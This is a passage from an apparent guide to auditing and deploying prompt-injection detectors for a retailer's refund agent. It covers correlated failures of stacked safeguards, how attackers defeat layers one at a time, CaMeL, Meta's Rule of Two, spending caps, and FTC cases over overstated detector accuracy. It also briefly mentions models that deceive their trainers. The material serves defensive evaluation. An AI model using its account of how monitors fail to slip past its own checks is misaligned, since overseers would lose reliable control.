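A good audit may cost more than it saves. Suppose the retailer plans to raise its refund limit from $50 to $500 because the vendor reports a miss rate of 10%. If the true rate is 50%, its 100 monthly attacks will cost $25,000 instead of $5,000. If the retailer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true rate is 50%, and would need three months to notice the losses, the expected extra loss from skipping the audit is 0.25 × 3 × $20,000, or $15,000. An audit that would reliably reveal the problem is worth buying at $10,000 but not at $50,000. At the higher price, the retailer could keep the $50 limit or raise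 it in small steps and watch its losses.

Many customers use the same detector, so they can share the cost of testing it against attacks. Each would then pay separately only to test its own false alarms, connections and staff. The experience in Gujarat is a warning against saving too much, since an audit priced below the cost of its measurements is likely to leave some of them out.

### Deadlines for fixes and retests

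AISI's testers share the problems they find, and The Star quotes Xander Davies, who leads the team, as saying that the companies try to fix them and report back. A vendor's word that it has fixed something is less convincing than a second test. There should also be a date for the repair, because without one a weakness can stay open for years, as TSA's did. The retailer's contract might set these limits:

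| Finding | Restrict the agent | Repair | Retest by the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack exposes customer data or takes a large sum | Same day | 14 days | 7 days after the repair |
| Attack takes a small sum | 3 days | 30 days | 14 days after the repair |
| False alarms exceed the agreed rate | Not needed | 60 days | 14 days after the repair |

Restricting the agent comes first because the retailer can do it alone, while a repair may depend on the vendor. For example, the retailer can send all refunds to a person. The restriction should stay in place until the retest succeeds. If the vendor misses a deadline, the retailer does not keep paying fraudulent refunds, but it loses some convenience and so has a reason to press the vendor to finish.

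The contract should name one person at the retailer responsible for each repair and require the auditors to publish a list of overdue repairs. It should also give the audit an expiry date. Six months might be reasonable for a refund agent, with an earlier retest whenever the retailer changes the model, detector, threshold or agent's tools, or wants to raise the refund limit again.

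## Why stacked detectors stop less than their separate scores predict

An audit of the whole system directly measures how many attacks get past all its safeguards. A retailer that has only a separate score for each detector has to estimate that number, usually by multiplying the detectors' miss rates. If the reading detector and the action detector each miss 1% of attacks, together they would seem to miss 1% of 1%, or 1 attack in 10,000.

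That result is correct only if the detectors miss attacks independently. In practice, an attack that gets past one detector is often more likely than average to get past the next.

### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards so that it stays safe when some fail. Nuclear plants, for example, combine reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

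*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from stacked safeguards depends on whether they fail together. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently. If all ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times the risk with the single safeguard.

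### The joint miss rate

Most real stacks are somewhere between these extremes. For two detectors that examine the same input, with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The second corrects for error correlation, φ, which measures how much the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. If φ is 0, the second term disappears. If φ is negative, the detectors tend to miss different attacks, and the stack does better than multiplication predicts.

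If both of the retailer's detectors miss 10% of attacks, the stack misses 1% when φ is 0, 4.6% when φ is 0.4, and 10% when φ is 1. In the last case, the retailer could switch off either detector without letting more attacks through.

A second detector can add little protection even when φ is low, because φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. If one detector misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 30%, the highest possible φ is about 0.15. At that value, every attack that gets past the better detector also gets past the worse one.

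### Two judges compared with a judge and a set of rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose. A good safeguard would block 560 of them, including attempts to steal data, expose passwords and destroy files. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns.

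| Stack | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus as judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same 29 of the 560 dangerous actions, while multiplying their separate miss rates predicts about six. The correlation between their misses (φ) was 0.43. The rules and Claude Opus missed the same seven, close to the predicted eight. So pairing Claude Opus with the rules caught more dangerous actions than pairing it with Claude Haiku, even though the rules missed more than Claude Haiku when each was tested alone.

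Yang turns these results into a count of equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). The two Claude judges are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers, and the rules plus Claude Opus are equivalent to 2.06. All four judges combined are equivalent to fewer than two independent layers.

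Using judges from different companies did not make the layers independent. On a smaller set of 431 dangerous actions, a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to only 1.26 independent layers. Different companies may train their models on much of the same public text, so a different supplier is weak evidence that a judge will make different mistakes.

A layer's own score can also be a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Yang tried an extra pack of rules that cut the rule set's miss rate by about a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. When he added the improved rules to stacks of three judges, they caught the same attacks the judges had missed as the old rules did. Nearly all the actions the pack newly caught were already blocked by all four judges. But a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of attacks by itself, caught a few that three judges had let through.

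The results also depend on whether referring an action to a human counts as a catch. The GPT-5.5 judge often referred actions instead of blocking them, and its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted and 9.8% if they did not. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on this choice, and each time counting referrals favored the judge that deferred to humans. A retailer with nobody available to read referrals should count them as misses.

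The rules' good result has limits. They missed only about 6% of attacks in two of the three collections, but Yang's team had used one of these to tune the rules and the other to patch them. On the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud services, they missed 53%. On a fourth collection, from another team, every layer missed most of the attacks, and the errors of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's team also did not test adaptive attackers, who can try to write actions that match none of the rules they know about. The study therefore shows that different kinds of safeguard can have nearly independent errors, but not that they will.

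### Why detectors miss the same attacks

Two detectors can have correlated errors even if they share no code or training data, because some attacks are hard for both. In the earlier example, 80 of the retailer's 100 fraudulent emails copy known attacks and 20 are new. Suppose each detector misses 1% of the copies and half of the new attacks, and that within each group, one detector's misses are independent of the other's.

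| | Share of attacks | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of known attacks | 80% | 1% | 0.01% |
| New attacks | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10.8% | 5.0% |

Multiplying 10.8% by itself gives 1.2%, but the stack misses 5.0%. Over all the attacks, φ is 0.40, close to what Yang measured for the two Claude judges, and the difference between easy and hard attacks explains all of it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which comes from work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two detectors' chances of missing a particular attack. If the misses on each attack are independent, then

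joint miss rate = average of *m*₁ × average of *m*₂ + covariance of *m*₁ and *m*₂

The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for one detector are usually hard for the other. Attackers can raise the joint miss rate by choosing these hard attacks. If all 100 emails in the example were new attacks, the stack would miss 25 instead of five, even with the same detectors. A deployer therefore needs a joint miss rate for each kind of attack as well as an average.

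Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method assumes that programs written separately will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test inputs. Many versions failed on the same inputs, far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stressed that they had tested only whether failures were independent, which is a narrower question than whether several versions are worth having.

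In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On average, a single program failed on 387 of a million inputs, and a vote among three programs failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

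A majority vote among three programs can fail when two are wrong, while a stack of detectors fails only when every layer misses. But the result still illustrates that a backup can be worth having and fall hundreds of times short of what would be expected if failures were independent.

### What happened when researchers attacked a whole stack

In some stacks, one layer changes what the next one receives, so even a correct joint miss rate for separate detectors may not describe the stack in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven defenses against jailbreaks. Two examine the wording of a prompt, and two are probes that look for signs of harm in the protected model's internal activity. A guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text, checks both prompts and answers. The last two are an extra instruction to refuse harmful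 requests and a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and chooses an answer by majority.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that people often confuse.

The defenses tended to fail on the same harmful requests even when the attacker wrote a different prompt for each defense. Much of this overlap arose because some requests are easier than others to get the model to answer. Among the 15 pairs of defenses that did not include the guard model, the correlation between failures (φ) was between 0.49 and 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on a model with no defense had a φ of 0.62, so correlations this high can occur without shared weaknesses in the defenses. Allowing for differences in difficulty removed 71% of the correlation.

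Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all the defenses on 800 attack prompts to see whether they missed the same ones. One wording filter and one probe had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Each also had a φ of 1 with a run that used no defense. A high φ can therefore mean that two detectors miss the same kinds of attack or that neither blocks anything, and testers need a run without any defense to tell which.

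A deployer most needs to know how often an attacker beats the whole stack. The guard model was so much stronger than the other six defenses that Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a stack without it.

| Six-layer stack without the guard model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | about 14% |
| Counting the requests on which every layer had failed separately | 47.3% |
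| Measured by attacking the whole stack | 57.3% |
| Strongest single layer | 64.7% |

The 47.3% estimate already allows for overlap between the layers, but it was ten points too low. Six layers together did better than the best one alone, but only by about seven points. None of the four two-layer stacks tested did better than its stronger layer alone. The best pair let through 65.7% of attacks, while one of its layers alone let through 64.7%.

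The combined layers also refused more harmless requests than expected. In separate tests, at least one layer refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts, but the complete seven-layer stack refused 83. Every layer had accepted the other 23 when tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to layers that change how the model responds, which can cause refusals that no layer would cause by itself.

When a stack blocks anything that any layer flags, correlated layers produce fewer false alarms because they tend to flag the same harmless cases. Two detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate have a combined rate of 1% if they flag the same harmless emails, and 2% if they flag entirely different ones. A deployer that adds unlike detectors to reduce shared misses may therefore have to accept more false alarms.

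The seven-layer stack, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers helped. Against a second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth as many tries, the guard model let through 19%. A stack that depends on one strong layer can get much weaker when attackers find a method that works against that layer.

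The protected models were old and small. Without defenses, 74% of attacks succeeded against Vicuna-7B, the main one, and current models are much harder to attack. On Llama 2, which also dates from 2023 but refuses more readily, none of 300 attacks got past all seven layers. Without the guard model, 6.3% got through, while the estimate from separate tests was 1.3%. The exact figures may not apply to a modern system, but the estimate was too optimistic on both models.

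### Inflated scores and correlated errors

A stack can miss more attacks than predicted because each detector misses more than its published score indicates, or because the detectors miss the same attacks. Suppose the retailer's two detectors each have a published miss rate of 1%, but actually miss 30% of attacks by people who adapt, and their misses have a φ of 0.4. The table separates the effects of the two errors.

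| True miss rate of each detector | φ | Stack misses | Compared with the promised 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | As promised |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.41% | 41 times as many |
| 30% | 0 | 9% | 900 times as many |
| 30% | 0.4 | 17.4% | 1,740 times as many |

Each of the two detectors misses 30 times as many attacks as claimed. The share of attacks that get past both is estimated by multiplying their miss rates, so correcting those rates raises the estimate by a factor of 900. Allowing for correlation between the detectors then roughly doubles it. With three detectors overrated by the same amount, correcting the miss rates would raise the estimate by a factor of 27,000.

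The size of each factor depends on which error the retailer corrects first. If it corrected for correlation first, that step would account for a factor of 41 and the true miss rates for a factor of 43. If the retailer could correct only one error, it should correct the miss rates. It would then expect the stack to miss 9% of attacks, about half the true figure. If it corrected only for correlation, it would expect 0.41%, which is far too low.

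Correlation between detectors matters more when the detectors are good. If two detectors have the same miss rate, correlation can raise their joint miss rate to at most 1/(miss rate) times what it would be if they were independent. That factor is about 3 when each misses 30% and 100 when each misses 1%. A deployer with weak detectors gains most from measuring how weak they are, but checking whether both miss the same inputs becomes more important when the two are excellent.

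### When each team relies on the others

People can weaken a stack even when the technology works as designed. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman explains Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

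One problem is that a single event can disable all the backups. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner that lost all its hydraulic lines because they ran through the same damaged part of the aircraft. The retailer would have a similar weakness if both detectors used the same language model, because a bad update could impair both. Another problem is overcompensation, Sagan's name for the risk compensation described earlier.

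Sagan's remaining reason is shirking: people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the large number of reviewers was part of the reason, but a smaller group might have missed the mistake too.

Teams that maintain stacked detectors can become less careful because they rely on each other's detectors. Suppose the retailer's two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and have a φ of 0.4, so the stack misses 4.6%. The reading detector's team gets complaints about false alarms and raises the threshold, expecting the action detector to catch whatever gets through. The action detector's team does the same, relying on the reading detector. If each detector now misses 20% and φ stays at 0.4, the stack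 misses 10.4%, slightly more than either detector missed alone before the changes. The change would have been fairly safe if only one team had made it.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then have a combined effectiveness of 84%, but six are useless. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, adding guards soon brings the combined effectiveness close to 100%. Bunn knew of no public data showing which model was closer to the truth, and noted that Sagan did not oppose hiring more guards.

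Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each one more effective. Guards may run away if they expect to lose, so a larger force may be more willing to stand and fight. More staff also allow a rule requiring two people for critical tasks. He recommended mock attacks to test how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A deployer can do something similar by giving one person responsibility for the joint miss rate and requiring a test of the whole stack before any team changes its threshold.

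### The case for defense in depth

Correlation reduces the benefit of another layer but rarely removes it. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, as long as it does not interfere with the other layers. In Yang's test, adding Claude Haiku to Claude Opus cut missed attacks from 59 to 29, despite a correlation of φ = 0.43. At $500 per missed attack, the second judge would have saved $15,000. That could easily justify its cost, even though multiplying the two judges' separate miss rates would have predicted savings of about $26,000.

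No single safeguard is reliable enough for the most dangerous uses of AI, and a deployer often cannot tell in advance which one will fail. A second layer helps protect the deployer if the test of the first was wrong. If the retailer's reading detector misses half of all attacks instead of 1%, a separate action detector may still prevent most of the losses. Several layers can also slow attackers down and give staff more chances to notice them.

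Stacked detectors offer less protection if attackers can work on one layer at a time. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 30 chance of getting past each of two independent layers. An attacker who has to beat both at once needs 900 attempts on average, but one who can solve each layer separately may need only about 60. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and others, who defeated a series of safeguards one after another. A deployer should therefore avoid telling users which layer blocked a request.

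Defense in depth is most convincing when the layers work in different ways. Ghanem argues that fixed checks, such as programs that test for known types of software fault, do not share a language model's assumptions and can provide independent evidence about the faults they cover. But they can miss other faults, just as Yang's rules can miss unfamiliar attacks. The retailer's refund cap works without recognising attacks, but it does not stop the agent from revealing customers' addresses.

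Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all take few resources with current models, and they have almost the same weaknesses. All three might fail if a model learned early on to deceive its trainers, or if checking an answer proved as hard as producing it. Combining them may therefore add less protection than combining three methods with different weaknesses.

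Other combinations look better in Dung and Mai's analysis. One pairs debate between AI systems in front of a human judge with a method that identifies and alters the internal activity behind unwanted behavior. The only condition they found that would clearly defeat both methods is a model generalizing from its training in dangerous ways. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgment about how the methods would behave in the future, so it can suggest which ones to combine but cannot supply a value for φ.

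### How to measure a stack

Ordinary logs hide how much two detectors overlap. If the reading detector blocks an email, the agent never acts on it, and the action detector never gets a chance to catch it. To measure the overlap, testers can set the reading detector to record its verdict without blocking anything, and run every attack through both layers on a test copy of the system. Invented results for 300 attacks might look like this:

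| | Action detector catches | Action detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading detector catches | 254 | 16 | 270 |
| Reading detector misses | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

Each detector misses 10% of attacks, so multiplying the miss rates gives an expected three joint misses, but there are 14, or 4.7%. The table also shows that without the action detector, the retailer would miss 16 more attacks. If a vendor offers an improved version of a detector, the retailer should check how many of the 14 joint misses it catches, since it may be better only on attacks that the other detector already stops.

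This test is a good way to choose layers, but it leaves out attackers who adapt and interactions between the layers. The testers should then attack the assembled stack with every layer blocking normally, and measure how many harmless emails it stops. They should repeat both tests after changing any layer, because a new version may score better and still overlap more with the rest of the stack.

A very low joint miss rate is hard to confirm. By the rule for tests with no successes, the retailer would need about 30,000 independent attacks without a single miss to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Testing each detector on a few hundred attacks and multiplying the miss rates would take fewer attacks, but it is valid only if the detectors miss attacks independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, rejected this shortcut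 for life-critical software. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

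## Deciding what to deploy and what to claim

A retailer that cannot confirm a very low miss rate still has to decide what its refund agent may do. The harm depends on how many attacks get through and how much each one costs, and the retailer usually has more control over the cost.

### From the vendor's sheet to a decision

Suppose the vendor reports a 1% miss rate, measured on a fixed set of old attacks. Outside auditors then find that 60% of determined attackers get a fraudulent refund within 100 tries. The retailer expects 20 such attackers a month. Each one who succeeds costs it $20,000, because the method keeps working until somebody notices. The agent saves $30,000 a month in staff time if it can pay refunds of any size, or $22,000 if it can pay each customer no more than $500 and staff handle the rest. These figures are illustrative.

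expected monthly fraud = attackers × share who succeed × loss per success

| Agent's limit | Share who succeed | Expected fraud | Staff savings | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% (claimed) | $4,000 | $30,000 | +$26,000 |
| None | 60% (audited) | $240,000 | $30,000 | −$210,000 |
| $500 per customer | 1% (claimed) | $100 | $22,000 | +$21,900 |
| $500 per customer | 60% (audited) | $6,000 | $22,000 | +$16,000 |

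The cap costs the retailer $4,100 a month if the vendor's figure is right and saves it $226,000 if the audit is right. The retailer should therefore keep the cap unless it is more than 98% sure of the vendor's figure.

A more precise audit would not change this. If 18 of 30 attackers succeeded in the audit, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%, and the agent without a cap would lose between $168,000 and $300,000 a month to fraud. It breaks even only if no more than 7.5% of attackers succeed.

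With the cap, the retailer hardly needs to know the miss rate. Even if the detector caught nothing, these attackers would take $10,000 a month and the agent would still net the retailer $12,000. The detector is worth only $4,000 a month against them, though it may still pay for itself by stopping casual fraud, which this calculation leaves out.

Other uncertain inputs could reverse the decision to deploy with a cap:

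- Accounts per attacker. If each attacker poses as four customers, expected fraud rises to $24,000, more than the agent saves.
- Number of attackers. The savings disappear above 73 attackers a month, which could happen if a working method spread online.
- Other harm. If one success in 100 also exposes the customer database, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss rises by $120,000 a month.

The number of attackers could also make the cap unnecessary, but only if the retailer faced fewer than one determined attacker a month.

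### Least privilege and spending caps

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. The refund agent might see only orders linked to the sender's address, and refund only the card used for the purchase. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, since an attacker may persuade a language model to ignore an instruction. An agent without access to the customer database cannot leak it, even if the detector misses an attack. These limits also mean that some honest customers will need a person's help, such as those whose card has expired.

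A limit on actions can add more protection than a second filter on text. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested pairs of defenses for agents. Pairs that only filtered or changed text let 7.1% of attacks succeed on average, while pairs that also restricted or checked the agent's actions let 1.7% succeed. With both kinds of pair, agents completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks than they did with the better of the two defenses alone.

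But limits help only if they exclude what the attacker wants. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, found no clear reduction in attacks from Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of four models, whereas in *AutoDojo* it lowered that share by at most 7 percentage points. *INFUSE* used its own adaptation of Progent for agents that work through a command line, so its result may not apply elsewhere. An agent that can run almost any command is also much harder to restrict than one that pays refunds.

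A spending cap gives a firmer guarantee, but how much it protects the retailer depends on what it covers. A cap per customer does little against someone with 40 accounts. Also capping the agent's total payments at $5,000 a day would limit the loss however many accounts there are. Attackers could then use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting, but this would cost much less than unlimited fraud. Holding each refund for a day would also give staff time to cancel it.

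### When human approval fails

Some actions, such as making a bank transfer or deleting an account, are hard to undo, so a deployer may require a person to approve them. Approval takes staff time and delays honest customers. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the action. Claude Code users, for example, approve almost every request they see.

Overload makes this worse. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check a refund properly and catches 80% of fraud that way. The reviewer can check 160 refunds in an eight-hour day, but if the agent sends 800, that leaves 36 seconds for each. A reviewer who checks 160 carefully and approves the rest unread will stop only 16% of the fraud. The retailer would do better to set the approval limit so that only 160 refunds a day need approval, and to cap the others at an amount it can afford to lose.

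According to a Maryland lawsuit, police with guns drawn handcuffed four teenagers outside a school in October 2025 after an AI gun detector mistook a bag of chips for a weapon. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that staff at Omnilert, the detector's maker, review alerts before passing them to schools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the complaint alleges that the detector's confidence was 90% and that the reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it anyway. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the teenagers' lawyers, says that officials canceled the alert but armed police still came. No court has tested these allegations, and they do not suggest that the reviewers were overloaded. Still, they give deployers a reason to test the whole chain, including whether a cancellation reaches the people about to act.

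The retailer can test its reviewers much as TSA tested its X-ray operators, by adding made-up fraud cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approve more of them on busy days, the queue is too long.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for agents that might meet prompt injections. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

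- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The refund agent has all three because it reads strangers' emails, looks up their orders and pays out money. The retailer could have a person approve every payment and reply, or it could replace the email with a web form on which logged-in customers choose an order and a reason from menus. The form would keep out injected instructions because no free text would reach the agent, but customers with unusual problems would have to contact staff.

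Meta also lets an agent change its permissions during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is easy to apply at the design stage and does not depend on a detector's score. But Meta gives no test results for it and warns that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes, or a customer who lies by choosing "arrived broken" from the retailer's menu.

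### Google DeepMind's CaMeL

CaMeL separates untrusted text from powerful actions inside the agent. It uses two language models and an interpreter, the software that carries out the agent's plan. For the refund agent, it might work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only trusted instructions, here the retailer's refund policy. It writes a short program that finds the order number in the email, looks up the order, checks that it belongs to the sender, and pays the original card if the policy allows.
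2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number. It cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the retailer's security policies.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, but it cannot add new steps. An email therefore cannot make the agent export the customer list. A false story about a broken lamp can still affect the refund decision, because the program has to consider what the customer says. Much refund fraud works that way, so the retailer would still need its cap.

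*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in early tests on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests mostly support the security result but find a much larger drop in task performance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks are weak evidence of how much CaMeL helps the newest models. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The few attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all did so where one agent handed work to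 another. An extended version that also keeps instructions and outside data apart between agents stopped all of them, but reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

Other tests from November 2026 compare CaMeL with cheaper defenses. In *DefenseComposer*, CaMeL completed 30% of ordinary tasks and used almost five times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. One cheaper pair of defenses completed 77.5% of tasks and let through 0.4% of attacks. More defenses were not always better, since a combination of four stopped every attack but completed only 5% of tasks.

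*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) introduced new attack cases, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense. With CaMeL, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, but only 27.5% of the tasks were completed. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove suspicious text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and 90% of the tasks were completed. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were only about 40 cases. CaMeL's lead over PromptArmor in security may therefore be due to chance, but the gap in task completion is far too large to be.

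*CapLite* (2026) reports that, across 15 small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, a design that does not rely on the model to write its own security rules, let through none and was equally useful at less than a fifth of the cost. Three other defenses completed more tasks but let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

These comparisons may undervalue CaMeL, because a defense that stops a benchmark's attacks can fail when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* notes that rewording an attack does not help against systems that track where information comes from, as long as their policies are correct, which is a demanding requirement. *INFUSE* found no clear reduction in attacks when it tested its own CaMeL-style control, so deployers can't assume that every product modeled on CaMeL has the same guarantee.

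The policies also have gaps. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks each tool call only just before it runs, so it can block an unapproved payment only after the agent has done the work leading up to it. CaMeL also has no natural way to require a later action, such as closing every complaint the agent opens. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and has the model repair any plan that breaks a rule.

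The refund agent may lose less usefulness than the agents in these benchmarks, which contain many different tasks. Most refunds follow the same few steps, so the retailer's programmers could write the program once and test it thoroughly.

### Deploy, limit, log or wait

Deploying the agent without extra limits makes sense if a missed attack costs little, or if an audit against adaptive attackers supports a miss rate low enough for the retailer. This option gives customers the fastest service and saves the most staff time. On the figures above, the retailer would need strong evidence that no more than about 2% of attackers succeed to prefer it to a $500 cap.

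Deploying with limits is usually the better choice when the miss rate is uncertain, because the retailer can work out its largest plausible loss without relying on the detector. The limits can also fail, for example when an attacker uses many accounts, so they need testing too. A retailer can start with a low cap and raise it as evidence accumulates, but serious attackers may wait until the cap is high enough to be worth their effort.

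If the detector is kept only for logging, it records its verdicts but blocks nothing, so its false alarms don't interrupt legitimate work. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a test in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. Logging also shows how the detector performs on the retailer's own mail before anyone relies on it. But logging doesn't stop attacks by itself, so the retailer also needs a cap it can accept, or a delay on payments that gives staff time to act on the flags.

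Waiting is best when one miss could do severe and permanent harm that no cap or permission can limit. But waiting has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. If the retailer waits three months to deploy the capped agent, it gives up about $48,000, and customers keep waiting days for refunds they could have had in minutes. Where a system would help patients or people in danger, withholding it could do more harm than the attacks would. The staff now doing the work also make mistakes. If they already lose $5,000 a month to the same 20 attackers, the capped agent adds $1,000 a month to the retailer's fraud losses, not $6,000.

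The capped agent looks like the best choice for this retailer. It can access only the sender's own orders, and a person approves larger refunds. The detector can log at first and start blocking once the retailer has measured its false alarms.

### Accuracy claims and the law

A vendor that overstates its detector's accuracy may also break the law. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Evolv Technologies. Evolv's AI-powered scanners check people for weapons in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

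According to the complaint, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A scanner that needs one setting to find weapons and another to ignore laptops cannot work as advertised, even if each claim is roughly true at some setting.

The complaint also concerned a test that Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the tester to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at the tester's conferences.

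Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, labor costs or test results. Any claim on these subjects must rest on competent and reliable evidence, produced objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. Some schools could cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to judge the scanners themselves. The order did not require Evolv to refund money schools had already paid. A deployer should therefore write a vendor's accuracy claim into the contract, with a right to cancel and receive a refund if an audit contradicts it.

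The case against Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text, involved a distribution shift. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy on all types of AI text. The model had allegedly been trained to classify only academic writing, but customers submitted marketing material. Its accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%.

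The FTC's analysis describes the 53% as accuracy on AI-generated text, while its press release describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content. CyberScoop quotes the agency as calling the detector "no better than a coin flip". That comparison is fair if the test also included human writing. If the 53% is only the share of AI text the detector caught, the comparison holds only if the detector also flagged about half of human writing.

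In August 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which bars Workado from advertising a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about a model's training and testing.

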